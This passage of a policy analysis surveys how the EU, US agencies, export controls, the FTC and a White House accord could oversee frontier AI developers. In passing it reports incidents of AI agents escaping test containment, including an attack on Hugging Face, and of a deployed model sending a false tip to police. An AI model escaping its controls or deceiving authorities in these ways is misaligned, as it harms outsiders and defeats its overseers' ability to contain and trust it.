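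The order's clearest result so far is that Colorado weakened its broader AI law. The order has not stopped laws on frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, Illinois passed SB 315 the next year, and California added its two auditing laws. The White House helped kill the Utah bill, but it did so with a letter to a Republican leader, which suggests that political pressure works best on the president's own party. Democrats will soon fully control six more states, where such pressure should be less effective.

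### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had several powers over these companies:

1. It can demand documents and information about a general-purpose model.
2. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer may have to give them access to the model, including its source code.
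3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can face the fines described earlier. No American regulator has such a clear right to examine a frontier model. However, the power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so Anthropic could stop selling a model in Europe and keep using it in San Francisco.

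By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

#### Is testing before release exempt?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests from which the agents escaped. They have a good argument for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

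The argument is weaker for a model already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been public for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic can't describe the incident as testing before release. The Commission would still have to show that the incident breached a duty that applies to that model.

A model that goes on sale later is a harder case. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run, which supports including tests done before the sale in the developer's risk assessment. If that reading is right, a company can avoid the duty by never releasing the model, so the EU may find the company's most dangerous research the hardest to regulate.

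The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act seems to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's test was supposed to be isolated. A lawyer could still argue that a test with live internet access counts as real-world testing. Lawmakers could end the dispute by applying the risk duties to any test that could affect outsiders.

#### How quickly the Commission acts

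The Commission's record with social media companies suggests that fines will be slow but threats can work quickly. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a rewards programme that it thought might make TikTok addictive. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU within two days, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme binding. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to make developers' safety promises binding. But TikTok gave up only a minor feature, and a developer would probably fight much harder over its best model.

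### Federal powers that already exist

#### Early access to models

Trump's June 2 order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so it avoids the problems of a fixed compute threshold. The NSA director decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. The voluntary access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

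An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters less than a developer's ability to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money, and its focus on cyberattacks leaves out biological weapons and automated AI research, though CAISI separately signed agreements in May to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

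#### Export controls

The export controls that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June worked far faster than any other measure here. Such controls can also restrict a model's use inside the company, since the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers apparently take informal requests more seriously when officials have just shown they can shut off a competitor's product.

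But the legal basis is uncertain. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, whereas a model's weights usually stay on American servers while foreigners send the model requests. The government would have to argue that giving someone access to the model is an export. Anthropic complied instead of testing that argument in court. Another company might go to court, particularly if the order threatened its main product for months.

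#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun an industry-wide investigation that Myrow says could take years. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It has to obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it.

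An order like Facebook's could force a developer to accept outside auditors without any new law. Facebook's order required privacy assessments every two years for 20 years, but they were not very effective. The assessor found Facebook's controls adequate for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that time that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. An order for an AI company would need to give its assessors better access and require them to test the safeguards.

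#### Purchasing and the defence bill

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer that won't meet its safety standards. A presidential memorandum of June 5 already calls for national security agencies to use AI that is reliable and controllable. But contracts alone provide little leverage. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

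Blacklisting a company has more force because it can discourage other government contractors from using its products. Earlier in 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over military uses of its models. Anthropic sued and won at least one early ruling (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). The government can use this power for any aim, including making a developer less cautious.

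Congress must still vote on a rider to the annual defence bill, but a rider can pass without a separate AI law. The bill enacted in December 2025 required intelligence agencies to assess the safety of the AI they use. The main proposals for the 2026 bill concern chips. Lau and colleagues report that one would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. These riders could slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't require American developers to make their models safer.

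### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
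- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and said that AI companies should police themselves. The commitments have no deadlines or stated penalties. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it narrow access, keep the results secret and still claim to have complied. Microsoft's chief executive and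 Amazon's founder attended the meeting, but neither signed, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord could still have some legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. California is already making this argument about OpenAI's earlier safety promises. The argument would be easiest to use against a company that had no outside auditor. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a company's controls were "robust". If California wins, companies may promise less, as some did when they made their safety frameworks vaguer.

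#### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and nine more joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting unreleased model weights, 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they didn't disclose, so the study is better evidence about openness than about safety.

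At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed up, and 12 had published one by late 2025. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and took until August to finish it.

Developers have been worse at keeping promises that demand more of them. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received close to that amount. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

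Hiring an auditor is a bigger commitment for a company than publishing a document, but a smaller one than giving up a fifth of its chips. Two of the accord's six signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had announced outside evaluators by mid-November, though both had promised them before signing. The accord is still off to a better start than its wording suggests.

### Preparing for a federal law, or replacing it

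State laws have influenced the bills in Congress. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, notes that the House draft of June 2026 copied much of its structure from the three state laws and expanded on the audits in the Illinois bill. OpenAI proposed the same approach that month and called it "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

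Voluntary measures could also become law. The accord says it "may make sense to codify" its steps, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the June framework could become a foundation for stronger oversight. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on the legislation he wants. Those steps at least show lawmakers that a developer can follow such rules and stay in business.

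There is also evidence that promises take the place of laws. The 2023 commitments led within months to an executive order that required developers to report large training runs and test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 and Congress never replaced it. The 2026 accord let Trump respond to public alarm without accepting new rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Senate talks had been in trouble for more than two weeks before the accord, so it didn't cause them to stall, but it may have made it easier for Republicans to abandon them.

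Older industries offer examples of both outcomes. American carmakers accepted federal pollution standards in 1965, after California had set its own and other states were considering theirs, because they preferred one national rule to many. In online privacy, by contrast, the FTC asked Congress for a law in 2000 while praising advertisers' new voluntary rules, and its new chairman withdrew the request a year later. About 20 states have since passed privacy laws, but Congress had not passed a general one by the end of 2025, partly because lawmakers disagreed over whether it should override state laws.

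Congress could easily fail to pass an AI law, as it has failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law, because disagreement over whether federal law should preempt state law is already one of the main obstacles. The most likely way to avoid this is for some companies to face stricter rules than their rivals. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out. If a judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models, while Google and Meta could carry on as before, it would have a strong commercial reason to ask Congress to bind all three.
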